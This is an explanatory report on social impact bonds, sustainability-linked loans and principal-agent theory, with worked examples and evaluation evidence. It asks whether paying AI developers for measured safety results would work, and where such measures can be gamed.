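# What social impact bonds and sustainability-linked loans show about paying AI developers for safety results

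## What is outcome-contingent financing?

Outcome-contingent financing is any arrangement in which a payment, a repayment or an interest rate depends on a measured result. Governments use it to fund social programmes such as job training and support for people leaving prison, and banks use it in lending to companies. In a social impact bond, investors fund a service in advance, and a government or foundation repays them only if the service achieves agreed results. In a sustainability-linked loan, a company borrows for any purpose, and its interest rate changes slightly when it meets or misses stated environmental or social targets. The first social impact bond dates from 2010 and the first sustainability-linked loans from about 2017. Whether a contract of this kind could make an AI developer safer depends on what the contract measures and who gets the money, and existing forms differ considerably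 on both.

### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

A charity that helps men leaving prison after short sentences might start with money, an office and a dozen caseworkers. These are its inputs. Its activities include meeting men at the prison gate and finding them rooms. Its outputs are the countable products of that work, say 800 men seen and 300 tenancies signed. The outcome is the change the payer wants, which here is less crime by these men after release.

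Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. The caseworkers can meet with all 800 men, and the men can still commit as many burglaries as they would have without any help. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, and attribution is working out how much of a change the programme caused. The payment measure, the quantity in the contract that decides how much the payer owes, also differs from the outcome. Nobody can count all the crimes these men commit, so a contract would probably count reconvictions, which also depend on how hard the police look for offenders.

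An ordinary grant to the same charity might require trained staff, a written resettlement plan for each man and a quarterly report. Meeting these requirements is checklist compliance, which the charity can achieve whether or not crime falls. For an AI developer, checklist items include a published safety policy and a completed set of tests, while an outcome would be fewer or less severe harms from its models. Checklists are popular because an auditor can confirm compliance from documents, and some of the procedures may well reduce harm. Confirming the outcome requires counting harms and estimating how many there would otherwise have been.

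Social Finance (2017), the organisation that launched the first social impact bond, describes the method as funding outcomes instead of activities and outputs. But several of the ten American and British projects reviewed in *Pay for Success* (US Government Accountability Office, 2015) also pay for outputs. Massachusetts agreed to pay for each young man who met a caseworker at least nine times in a quarter to discuss readiness for work. A British adoption project earns £8,000 when a child joins its register, £23,000 when the child moves in with an adoptive family, £6,800 if the placement lasts one year, and another £15,800 if it lasts two. Registration therefore accounts for about 15% of the £53,600 total.

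One attraction of paying for outputs is that payments can start sooner. Massachusetts made its first payments for those meetings in May 2015, while its first payments for reduced imprisonment were not due until autumn 2017. New York State pays for an output, placing former prisoners in temporary jobs, only if the group's days in jail or prison also fall by at least 8% compared with a control group.

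### A social impact bond, step by step

A social impact bond has two defining features, according to *The Evolution of Social Outcomes Partnerships in the UK* (Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi, 2024). Someone pays for outcomes, and a third party puts up repayable money in advance, with repayment depending at least partly on those outcomes. Americans usually call it a pay-for-success contract, and the UK government has called it a social outcomes partnership since 2023. It isn't a bond in the usual sense, because nobody promises the investors their money back.

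Five parties take part.

1. The outcome payer, usually a government body, decides what result it wants and what it will pay. Some payers publish a rate card, which is a price list for specified outcomes.
2. The investors provide the money to run the service. They may be foundations, banks or wealthy individuals.
3. The intermediary raises that money, negotiates the contracts and oversees the work. The word is a loose one: Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi (2026), in *Transforming Public Services*, count at least four different jobs under it, from consultancy to managing the investors' fund.
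4. The service provider, often a charity, runs the programme.
5. The verifier measures the result, and the outcome payer pays or withholds money on that finding. GAO calls this party the evaluator, and in some projects a separate validator certifies the evaluator's work.

In a hypothetical example, a city wants fewer reconvictions among 1,000 men leaving prison. Investors put in $5 million. The intermediary keeps $500,000 for its own work and passes the other $4.5 million to the charity. Five years later, a verifier compares the men's reconvictions with those of a similar group who had no help. The city owes $600,000 for each 1% by which the men's reconvictions are lower, up to $6 million, but owes nothing if the reduction is below 5%. The city estimates that it saves $800,000 in police, court and prison costs for each 1%.

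| | Success | Partial success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in reconvictions | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| City pays investors | $6.0 million | $3.6 million | nothing |
| City's estimated saving | $8.0 million | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Investors' gain or loss | +$1.0 million | −$1.4 million | −$5.0 million |
| Charity receives | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |

The charity's income is the same in every column. The investors carry the risk, which in theory gives them a reason to watch the charity closely and press it to change what isn't working. If the program succeeds, they earn a modest return of a little under 4% a year over the five years. In the failure column, the 3% reduction may be luck, but if it is real, the city has saved $2.4 million without paying anything. Because of the 5% threshold, the investors get nothing for a 4.9% reduction but $3 million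 for a 5% reduction.

Some real contracts have such cliffs. In a project for adolescents at New York's Rikers Island jail, the city agreed to pay between $4.8 million and $11.7 million if days spent back in jail fell by at least 8.5%, and nothing otherwise. The evaluator found no reduction, so the city paid nothing. Utah's preschool contract has no threshold. The state pays about $2,590 a year for each child in a tested group who is not in special education that year, so a programme that keeps half as many of these children out of special education earns about half as much.

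Social Finance's first bond, launched in 2010, funded support for men leaving Peterborough prison in eastern England. Seventeen investors put up £5 million, and the Ministry of Justice eventually repaid them with a return of just over 3% a year, after reoffending was 9% lower than in a national comparison group. By 2025 Social Finance counted 320 such bonds in 35 countries, which had raised at least $861 million. These are small contracts, averaging about $2.7 million each.

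Governments have tried to increase the number of social impact bonds by setting up outcomes funds, which pool money to pay for results across many projects. The UK's £70 million Life Chances Fund supported 29 projects between 2016 and 2025. In July 2025 the government announced its successor, the £500 million Better Futures Fund, in a press release, *Largest fund of its kind to support vulnerable kids & families*. The new fund aims to help up to 200,000 children over ten years and to raise another £500 million from councils, investors and philanthropists. According to the official guidance, *Better Futures Fund* (2026), a first round of £37 million opened on 9 September 2026, with awards due early in 2027. Most of the fund is reserved for a second round starting in summer 2027.

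### A sustainability-linked loan, step by step

A company's bank loan usually costs a benchmark interest rate plus a margin. In a sustainability-linked loan, the margin depends partly on the company's environmental or social performance, but the company can spend the money on anything. The Loan Market Association (LMA), a trade body, publishes the standard terms in its voluntary *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025). Under these principles, the borrower and lenders choose a payment measure before or at signing and set a target for each year of the loan, or less frequent targets if they have a strong reason. The targets should go beyond both business as usual and regulatory requirements. At least once a year, the borrower reports its performance, an outside reviewer verifies the figure, and the margin changes accordingly.

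*Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, by Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, illustrates the pricing with a margin of 175 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that drops by 5 if the borrower meets its target. Suppose a cement maker that emits 600 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement borrows $1 billion on those terms, with a target for reducing that figure. If the company misses the target by 5 kilograms or less, the margin stays the same, and if it misses by more, the margin rises by 5 basis points.

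| Year tested | Target | Verified result | Margin for the next year | Cost of that margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 585 | 580 (met) | 170 basis points | $17.0 million |
| 2 | 570 | 578 (missed) | 180 basis points | $18.0 million |
| 3 | 555 | 558 (near miss) | 175 basis points | $17.5 million |

On $1 billion, 5 basis points is $500,000 a year and 25 basis points is $2.5 million. Over the three years in the table, the company pays $52.5 million in margin, the same as it would have paid on an ordinary loan with a margin of 175 basis points. These figures apply only if the company has drawn the whole amount. Many linked loans are revolving credit lines, which a company draws on only when it needs cash, and an undrawn line has little or no interest to adjust.

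Actual adjustments are closer to 5 basis points than to 25. *Responsible Capital*, a survey by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that they are typically a few basis points. Reorg (2023) found that the combined adjustment in riskier European company loans had levelled off in 2022 at 7.5 to 10 basis points in either direction. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares sustainability and credit adjustments in two loans. The packaging company Crown Holdings pays 2.5 basis points more or less for each notch on its sustainability rating, whereas a one-notch credit downgrade would have raised the rate on a loan to the computer maker HP by 12.5. Auzepy and colleagues found many loans with no penalty, in which the rate could only fall.

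Crown's contract also shows that a linked loan does not have to measure an outcome. One of the earliest linked loans, a €1 billion credit line that sixteen banks agreed with the Dutch health-technology company Philips in 2017, did not measure one either. According to ING (2017), the coordinating bank, the interest rate falls if Philips's rating from the research firm Sustainalytics rises. A rating is an outside firm's score, and it can rise without a matching real-world improvement. Kim and colleagues found that 29% of loans with publicly disclosed measures used such a rating.

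Most sources date the first sustainability-linked loan to 2017, though *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) puts it in 2016. The market then grew very fast. LMA's *Sustainability-Linked Loans* reports that new lending peaked at $610 billion in 2021 and was $463 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure alone is more than 500 times all the capital that social impact bonds had raised by 2025. But very little of this money depends on results. If the interest rate on all of 2024's lending changed by 5 basis points, the difference would be about $230 million a year, while investors in a social impact bond can lose everything they put in.

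Two related instruments come up later in this report. A sustainability-linked bond is tradable and often has a single test date, with a penalty if the borrower misses the target. For example, the interest rate on a five-year bond from the Italian power company Enel was set to rise by 25 basis points if renewables made up less than 55% of the company's capacity at the end of 2021, according to BNP Paribas' *Italian energy company issues groundbreaking SDG-linked bond*. Investors in a catastrophe bond, which sets no target for anyone, earn high interest but lose their money if a disaster defined in advance, called the trigger, occurs.

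### Who receives the money

In Peterborough, the Ministry of Justice paid for a reduction in crimes that neither the charities nor their investors had caused. The cement maker's lenders, by contrast, reward it for reducing its own emissions.

A linked loan also lacks a true outcome payer, because the banks aren't buying cleaner air when they cut the margin. They earn more when the borrower misses its target, which Norton Rose Fulbright calls a conundrum for lenders. Investors in a catastrophe bond neither cause the disaster nor do anything to prevent it. They receive interest for bearing the risk, and the issuer keeps their money if the disaster happens.

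An AI developer would usually be in the cement maker's position. This is clearest for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, because it builds the system that might do harm, decides when to release it, and holds many of the records a verifier would need. Any reward for safety would compete with whatever the company expects to earn by releasing a model sooner. The payer would also have to decide which safety results the developer already owes the public, much as targets under the loan principles should go beyond what regulation requires. However, a non-profit that finds dangerous flaws in other companies' models, or a contractor that protects hospitals against AI-assisted break-ins, would be in the position of the Peterborough charities, and an outcome payer could fund either through something close to an ordinary social impact bond.

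## When should paying for results work in theory?

Paying for results is useful when a payer can't observe someone's work but can observe something that depends on it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where the payer is the principal and the person doing the work is the agent. Their models show how much of the pay should depend on the result, and in some common situations none of it should.

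### Pay tied to a noisy measure

The simplest contract is a straight line:

pay = s + b × m

Here m is the payment measure, s is a fixed sum, and b is the amount paid for each extra unit of m. If m counts dollars of benefit to the payer, a b of 0.3 means the contractor earns 30 cents for each extra dollar of measured benefit. A b of 0 is a fixed salary, and a b of 1 passes all of any measured gain or loss on to the contractor.

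The measure is the contractor's effort plus luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a review of the theory, derives the best value of b. With a simple cost of effort, the derivation goes like this:

1. An amount of effort a costs the contractor ½ × c × a², so each extra unit costs more than the last, and c sets how quickly the cost rises. The contractor works until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which is where a = b/c.
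2. The contractor dislikes risk, to a degree r, and would give up ½ × r × b² × σ² to be rid of the luck in its pay.
3. The total gain to both sides is the benefit minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk: a − ½ca² − ½rb²σ². The fixed sum s drops out, since it only moves money from one side to the other.
4. Putting b/c in place of a and choosing the b that makes this total largest gives b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

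The example is a small charity that would pay about $430,000 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $1 million. In units of $1 million, this means r = 1, and c is also 1. The table compares a fairly reliable measure, in which luck has a standard deviation of $0.5 million, with a poor one, in which it is $2 million.

| | Reliable measure | Poor measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Best b | 0.8 | 0.2 |
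| Benefit from the charity's effort | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of that effort | $320,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of risk | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Net gain | $400,000 | $100,000 |

If the payer used the poor measure and kept b at 0.8, the cost of risk would rise to $1.28 million, and the two sides together would be $800,000 worse off than with no contract. More frequent measurement helps because the average of twelve independent readings has a twelfth of the variance of one reading. Using that average would raise the best b for the poor measure from 0.2 to 0.75.

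This trade-off matters much less for a large company. If r is close to zero, the best b is close to 1 however noisy the measure is, and Gibbons suggests that risk aversion may matter less in contracts between firms than in contracts with individuals. So noise alone is a weak argument against paying a rich AI developer for results.

The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a contract with a step in it can do better than a straight line in this model. The contractor gets its normal pay unless the result falls below a very low floor, in which case it gets far less. It almost always receives the normal pay, so it bears little risk, but fear of the penalty keeps it working. However, Mirrlees's contractor chooses its effort only once. Over a whole year, as Gibbons points out, a contractor that has already cleared the threshold or fallen hopelessly short of it has no reason to keep going.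 The Rikers Island contract, which paid nothing for a reduction below 8.5%, had this kind of threshold. A straight line avoids the problem because it pays the same for each additional unit of result.

### Two tasks and one measure

The discussion so far has assumed that the contractor has only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) covers contractors with several tasks, some of which the payer can't measure. Its running example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drop activities that encourage curiosity or improve writing, because the exams don't measure these.

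For a contractor that doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best b can be written as:

b = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much unmeasured effort the contractor drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best b is 0.75 when d is 0.25, and zero when d is 1. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and d is 0.75, the best b is −0.5, which means the payer should charge the contractor for good scores. When work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the payer should pay more than B₁. Noise and risk aversion shrink b further, as in the basic model.

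Suppose an AI developer has 100 staff hours a week to split between two safety tasks. One is fixing faults that show up on an agreed test, and the other is looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. The payer can measure only the first. Each task is worth little without the other, so let the public value of the work be $1,000 × √(measured hours × unmeasured hours). Each task also brings the developer a private benefit, such as fewer customer complaints, worth $1,000 × √(hours spent on that task). The payer then adds a bonus for each hour's worth of improvement on the test.

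| Bonus per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Bonus paid | Public value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 50 | 50 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $21 | 64 | 36 | $1,300 | $48,000 |
| $56 | 80 | 20 | $4,500 | $40,000 |
| $105 | 90 | 10 | $9,500 | $30,000 |

By the last row, measured work has risen by 80% while public value has fallen by 40%. The payer has spent $9,500 to bring this about, and anyone looking only at the test results would call the contract a success.

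This developer at least has its own reasons to keep doing some unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a harsher result for a contractor that doesn't care how it divides its time. If the unmeasured task is essential, any bonus for the measured task moves all of the contractor's time to that task and makes the job worthless. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

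The effect of a bonus depends largely on where the extra hours come from. In the table, they can only come from other safety work. If the developer instead hired more people, so that it spent 80 hours on the measured task and still spent 50 on the unmeasured one, the public value would rise to about $63,000. A bonus is much safer when it draws staff from product development than from other safety work.

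Another remedy is to split the work. In a second model, Holmstrom and Milgrom let the payer divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other worker the rest, with weaker bonuses. An AI payer could do something similar by paying an outside group for each confirmed flaw while funding open-ended research at a fixed rate. This works only if the tasks can be separated, unlike speed and care in laying bricks for the same wall.

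### Measures that move differently from the goal

Even a measure that covers everything a contractor does can misdirect the contractor's effort if it gives some things too much weight. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that when pay depends on something other than the payer's actual objective, the best contract generally falls short of the ideal, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

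Gibbons gives a version with two activities that don't compete for time. Say that a developer can repair the underlying cause of a fault, which adds 3 to safety and 1 to the test score for each unit of effort. It can also train its model on questions that resemble the test, which adds 1 to safety and 3 to the score. The best b is the sum of the products of these effects, divided by the sum of the squared effects on the score:

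b = (3×1 + 1×3) / (1² + 3²) = 0.6

Even with this b, the developer puts three times as much effort into training for the test as into repair, while the payer would like the reverse. The contract produces 36% of the net gain that a perfect measure would. If the payer raises b to 1, the share drops to 20%, because the developer trains even more for the test, which mostly improves the score.

A measure's past correlation with the goal is poor evidence of how people will act once money depends on the measure. Gibbons, drawing on later work by Baker, explains why. A division's accounting earnings and its company's share price both rise in a boom, so they may be closely correlated. But a manager paid on earnings can still neglect long-term investment, which the share price reflects and this year's earnings don't. Safety scores could have the same defect. Newer models might score better on a test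 and also cause fewer accidents because they are more capable in general. A developer that trains specifically for the test could then raise its score without preventing any accidents.

### What outside investors add

In a social impact bond, the charity's own b is usually zero, as in the earlier reconviction example. This solves one problem from the basic model, because investors with many other holdings can bear a loss that would bankrupt a charity. But it removes the charity's financial reason to try harder, unless the investors give it one.

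In *Social Impact Bonds*, Pauly and Swanson (2014) compared this arrangement with an ordinary performance contract, in which the charity deals directly with the government and borrows the money it needs. Suppose a programme costs $1 million, the government will pay $1.4 million for success and nothing for failure, and everyone agrees that the chance of success is 75%. The expected payment is $1.05 million, a 5% return. Commercial investors want 8%, so they would refuse, but socially minded investors will accept 5%.

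Either a social impact bond or a risky loan to the charity would raise the $1 million from the socially minded investors. With the loan, the charity would repay $1.4 million if the programme succeeded and default if it failed. The charity could also borrow from commercial investors if a donor added $30,000 whatever the result, to bring their expected receipts up to the $1.08 million they want. All three methods fund the same programme with the same chance of success. If the social impact bond's complicated contracts make it even slightly more expensive to set up, it is the worst of the three.

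The equivalence assumes that charities can borrow, which is truer in some fields than in others. Pauly and Swanson cite a review of American tax filings from 1987 to 1996 in which 87% of housing non-profits had taken out loans, but only 18% of those working on crime and legal matters had. This gives some support for using the bonds in prison projects like Peterborough's.

*A Theory of Social Impact Bonds* (Tortorice, Bloom and colleagues, 2022) compares the bonds with ordinary government borrowing and reaches a similar equivalence. The equivalence holds when everyone has the same information and the government has no special dislike of paying for failures. The two papers then break the equivalence in different ways.

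Pauly and Swanson argue that investors matter if their own effort, which a contract can't specify, makes success more likely. In the paper's example, a donor who sits on the charity's board and an investor in the bond both value the programme's success at $200,000 for its own sake, but the investor also receives $1.4 million if it succeeds. The investor therefore works as if success were worth $1.6 million and, because the example assumes that effort gets steadily harder, puts in eight times as much effort as the donor. Some of that effort might go into choosing better programmes. The investors must know something about prisons or diabetes and be able to get involved. If they merely hold the bond, the original equivalence returns. Confident investors with bad ideas could also make the programme worse.

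Tortorice and colleagues study an effect that arises when investors and the government disagree about a programme's chance of success. For example, a $1 million programme would yield $1.4 million in benefits if it works, and investors want an 8% return. A government that puts the chance of success at 60% expects $840,000 in benefits, so it won't borrow to pay for the programme. Investors who put the chance at 85% will fund it in return for $1.27 million on success. The government expects to pay 60% of that, about $760,000, which is less than the $840,000 in benefits it expects. The investors may well know more than the government, particularly if they have studied the provider's earlier trials. But the paper assumes that the programme is worth funding. If the investors are simply too optimistic, the bond funds a bad programme, although the investors bear the financial loss.

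A government may also dislike paying for failures more than the money alone would justify, perhaps because voters punish waste. For the same programme, a government that only counts money would borrow if it thought the chance of success was at least 77%. If each dollar spent on a failure feels like two, that minimum rises to 87% under Tortorice and colleagues' formula. A social impact bond avoids the problem because the government pays nothing for a failure. Tortorice and colleagues mention an early precedent from the American Civil War, when the US Navy agreed to pay for the radically designed ironclad warship *Monitor* only if it won in battle.

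None of these arguments gives much reason to involve outside investors when paying a large AI developer for safety results. The company can already raise money and bear losses, and its own staff have far more influence over the safety of its models than a lender does. Investors have more to offer a small safety non-profit. It may be unable to wait years for payment, and a specialist investor may understand its methods better than a government department does.

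### Results or required procedures

These models support paying for results when the payer can measure them often and with little noise, and when the contractor can't easily raise the measure except by doing what the payer wants. The contractor must also be able to bear the loss if the result is bad, and few companies could pay for a catastrophe. Very rare harms are far from meeting the first condition. If a developer's precautions halve the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no disaster in ten years rises only from about 99% to 99.5%. A payer who counts disasters would almost certainly see none, whether or not the developer took the precautions.

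Fixed pay with required procedures works better than paying for results when the important work is hard to measure and competes with work that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a payer can encourage a task without rewarding it, by restricting whatever competes with it. An office can ban personal phone calls more easily than it can limit them to 2% of the working day. In their model, the harder it is to measure how well someone does their main job, the weaker the bonuses should be and the more outside activities the employer should forbid. They describe the rigid rules of bureaucracy as "an optimal response to difficulties in measuring and rewarding performance". Similarly, an AI developer might be barred from releasing a model before outside testers have finished with it. The developer could no longer release sooner by skipping the tests, so it would give up less by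 doing them properly. The payer can also easily check the release date.

A payer could also require the developer in the earlier table to spend at least 50 hours a week looking for unknown dangers. That would restore the $50,000 of public value if the staff did the work well, but an auditor could confirm from timesheets only that they logged the hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result in favour of fixed wages depends on their stated assumption that people will do a certain amount of good work without a bonus. Many safety researchers probably would. But a company that saw the hours only as a cost could comply with the rule and learn nothing. If the payer then rewarded it for completed paperwork, the paperwork would become the measured task and take hours away from everything else.

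Payers can also use judgement where formulas fail. Gibbons notes that workers at the manufacturer Lincoln Electric earned a set amount for each piece they made, but about half of their pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of their cooperation, dependability and ideas. Courts can't enforce a promise to judge fairly, so such arrangements last only while both sides value the relationship more than what they could gain by cheating. This approach might work for a government that expects to buy AI services from the same few companies for years, but it could not work for a one-off safety prize.

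## Have social impact bonds improved results?

Some of the services that social impact bonds funded have worked and some haven't, but the evidence on whether the bonds made any of them work better is much weaker. A trial can show that giving homeless people flats keeps them out of jail, but the same flats might have done as much under an ordinary grant. An evaluator has to compare similar services under different contracts to credit the bond, and few have managed to do this.

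### Did the funded services work?

Four projects with unusually careful evaluations had mixed results. The One Service helped men leaving Peterborough prison with housing, benefits and training. Adolescents jailed on Rikers Island attended group therapy meant to improve their decisions. Denver housed people who kept moving between homelessness and jail. South Carolina expanded the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child is two.

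| Project | People studied | Compared with | Main result | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peterborough | About 2,000 men leaving short sentences | Matched men from other prisons | 9.0% fewer reconvictions | £5 million repaid, plus just over 3% a year |
| Rikers Island | Jailed 16- to 18-year-olds | Similar adolescents from earlier years | No significant change | Nothing |
| Denver | 724 people with frequent arrests | Randomly chosen control group | 27% fewer days in jail | About $9.6 million on $8.6 million invested |
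| South Carolina | 5,670 pregnant women on low incomes | Randomly chosen control group | No significant change in birth outcomes | Nothing earned for healthier births |

The Peterborough figure covers every man who left the prison after a sentence of less than a year, whether or not he accepted any help, so the charities couldn't improve it by choosing cooperative clients. Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014), in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, matched each of the first 936 men with ten men from other prisons who had similar ages, criminal records and sentences. The Peterborough men had 142 reconvictions per 100 men for offences in the year after release, compared with 155 for the matched men, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond HMP Doncaster Payment by Results pilots* (2014). That is 8.4% fewer, or a difference of about 120 reconvictions.

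The size of the effect depends on how reoffending is counted. Payment was based on the number of court appearances that ended in a conviction, so a man sentenced for six burglaries on the same day counted once. Statisticians at the Ministry of Justice also compared the number of offences, including those that ended in a police caution. By that count, the Peterborough men had only 2.1% fewer offences than the matched men.

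Under the contract, investors would receive an early payment if reconvictions fell by 10% in any single group of about 1,000 men, and a final payment if they fell by 7.5% overall. The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* reports a 9.7% reduction in the second group. Both groups had missed the 10% threshold, so the investors had to wait for the combined figure of 9.0%, which was published in 2017.

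That figure is uncertain. The first group's result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, reports that he and a colleague couldn't reproduce it and instead estimated a 2.6% reduction in reconvictions. If the contract had used that estimate, the average reduction for the two groups would have been roughly 6%, and the investors would have received nothing. The two estimates are statistically compatible, because both fall well within the margin of error. In a related analysis, Dorsett found that the data for the first group were consistent with anything from a 17% fall in reconvictions to a 3% rise.

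The second group's result depended on how the assessors treated men who had left more than one prison during the period. Under the original rule, a man who left another prison and later left Peterborough was counted in the Peterborough group. The assessors worried that this put too many persistent offenders in that group, so they assigned each man by his first release instead. Dorsett tried both rules on a slightly smaller set of prisons and found a reduction of 6.7% under the old rule and 12.7% under the new one. The first figure would miss both payment thresholds and the second would clear both, but the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The assessors matched the men using data that left out reoffending, so it's unlikely that anybody chose the rule for its result. The One Service probably did reduce reconvictions, but nobody can say with much confidence that the reduction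 was above 7.5%.

On Rikers Island, the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, compared adolescents who entered the jail after the therapy began with similar adolescents from earlier years. It used 19-year-olds, who weren't eligible for the therapy, to account for other changes over time. The comparison showed no significant reduction in jail days, so the city paid nothing. The bank Goldman Sachs had lent $7.2 million for the programme, but the foundation Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed $6 million of the loan. The bank therefore lost $1.2 million and the foundation lost $6 million.

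The Denver evaluation is much stronger because it was a randomised trial. Cunningham, Gillespie and colleagues at the Urban Institute, another research organisation, published the results in 2021 as *Breaking the Homelessness-Jail Cycle with Housing First*. Everyone eligible had been arrested at least eight times in three years. The city had too few places for them all, so it held a lottery. It offered 363 people a subsidised flat with support from caseworkers, while another 361 got the usual services. Over the next three years, the people offered housing had 34% fewer contacts with the police and 40% fewer arrests than the control group, and they spent less time in jail. Of those who moved in, 77% were still in stable housing after three years. The city paid investors for days in housing and for reductions in jail time. The housing payments rewarded something close to an output, but the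 trial leaves little doubt that the programme also achieved the outcome of less time in jail.

South Carolina's trial was larger still, but its results, which McConnell and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2022, were disappointing. They randomly assigned about two-thirds of the women to nurse visits, then counted babies who were premature, small or underweight, or who died around the time of birth. At least one of these outcomes occurred in 26.9% of births in the nurse-visit group and 26.1% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the results were consistent with anything from a drop of 2.1 percentage points to a rise of 3.1. Premature birth was one of the contract's payment measures, and the state owed nothing for it. The state had promised up to $7.5 million if the programme met all its targets, but that money would have funded more nurse visits rather than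 repaying the original funders, most of which were foundations.

The South Carolina failure is the more surprising of the two because earlier randomised trials had made the Nurse-Family Partnership one of the best-supported social programmes in the United States, although their evidence for effects on births was weaker than for some other outcomes. In Tortorice and colleagues' theory, a bond can help when investors know more than the government about which programmes work. Neither Goldman Sachs on Rikers Island nor the funders in South Carolina picked a programme that improved its main outcome. Two projects are far too few to show that investors choose badly, but they do show that a project still needs a control group, even with careful investors, advisers and negotiations.

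### Did paying by results add anything?

None of these evaluations compares a bond with another way of funding the same service. Denver's control group got the usual services rather than supportive housing funded by an ordinary grant, so the trial measures the combined effect of the housing and the bond. Peterborough's evaluation also measures the service and the bond together, although a policy decision there nearly created a better test by accident.

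The Peterborough bond was supposed to cover three groups of men. In 2014, the government was about to introduce supervision for all prisoners leaving short sentences, so it ended the bond early and paid for the third group's support under an ordinary fee-for-service contract. Because the service and the prison stayed the same, an evaluator could have compared these men with similar prisoners, as with the earlier groups, and checked whether the reduction in reoffending shrank once the investors had left. But the Ministry of Justice gives no result for the third group. The comparison would also have been imperfect, because the new national supervision would have affected some of the men.

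The method of payment may have made little difference to the caseworkers. For *The payment by results Social Impact Bond pilot at HMP Peterborough*, Disley, Giacomantonio and colleagues (2015) interviewed 29 people involved in running or funding the project and 15 of the former prisoners. The charities were paid upfront or as a fee for service throughout, so they didn't lose anything if reconvictions stayed high. Staff liked how quickly they could get money for a night in a bed and breakfast or credit for a client's phone. They also had a full-time director and a shared database for reviewing their work. Disley and colleagues point out that other projects have had similar features without a social impact bond.

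A second British prison project put the incentive directly on the organisation doing the work. From October 2011, Serco, the company running Doncaster prison, stood to lose 10% of its main contract payment unless the share of released prisoners who were reconvicted fell at least 5 percentage points below its 2009 level. The share fell from 58.0% to 52.2%, and Serco kept the money. However, Ministry of Justice figures show that it had already dropped to 53.4% among men released in the year before the project began, so Serco was mostly rewarded for a change that came before the project. Serco's work may have contributed to the remaining 1.2-point fall, but the later prisoners were also somewhat less likely to reoffend to begin with, judging by their ages and criminal records.

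Larger programmes have produced much more data, though most of it compares projects with their own plans. The National Lottery Community Fund, which distributes lottery money to good causes, ran a £40 million programme called Commissioning Better Outcomes from 2013 to 2024. The programme helped pay for 27 contracts in England. *Commissioning Better Outcomes Independent Evaluation Synthesis Report* (Ronicle, Stanworth and Sasse, 2025) includes outcome data from 24 of them. It also includes in-depth studies of nine sets of related projects, each with up to three rounds of interviews and document reviews.

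The projects achieved 83% of their planned outcomes on average. Results ranged from 18% for a project in Norfolk that taught people to travel independently to 207% for one in west London that supported schoolchildren. Fifteen of the 24 projects achieved at least 75% of their plan. Outcome payers spent £43.3 million, or 90% of what they had planned, partly because some projects that fell behind negotiated a higher price for each outcome.

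The 83% is hard to interpret because each project wrote its own plan, often with very little evidence about what was possible. Ronicle and colleagues found that charities and intermediaries had a reason to promise too much, because they had to sell the idea to a local authority or health service. A project could therefore miss its target by a wide margin and still do more good than the service it replaced. A project could also meet its target and do less good than that service, since most of the contracts didn't measure how many of the outcomes would have happened anyway.

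The Life Chances Fund's totals have the same weakness. By September 2024, its 29 projects had worked with 54,213 people, 90% of whom had achieved at least one outcome that the fund recognised. But the ten most common types of payment measure listed by Anastasiu and colleagues include outputs rather than outcomes, such as joining a programme, engaging with it and completing a wellbeing assessment. The 18 completed projects averaged 87% of their target for the outcome they considered most important. This figure isn't directly comparable with the lottery programme's 83%, because the Life Chances Fund measured projects against their best case and the lottery programme measured them against their most likely case.

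The fund's evaluators at the University of Oxford tried to isolate the effect of the contracts. They looked for projects with a similar service under an ordinary contract, enough clients for a statistical comparison, good records and staff willing to help for several years. Most of the 29 projects did not meet all of these criteria. The evaluators studied a housing project in Kirklees, in northern England, and a group of five employment projects. Projects with good records and willing staff may well be better run than average, so the results might make the contracts look more effective than they are.

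Kirklees Council used to pay charities a fee to provide housing support to people with problems such as homelessness, addiction and domestic abuse, then moved to an outcomes contract with largely the same charities. The evaluators linked the charities' records to government data on jobs and benefits, and matched clients under the new contract with similar clients under the old one. Those under the new contract were 5 percentage points more likely to be in work in the first year after the support and 6 points more likely in the second. They earned £518 more on average in the first year and £402 more in the second, but these differences could easily be due to chance. They were also more likely to stay off the housing part of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes.

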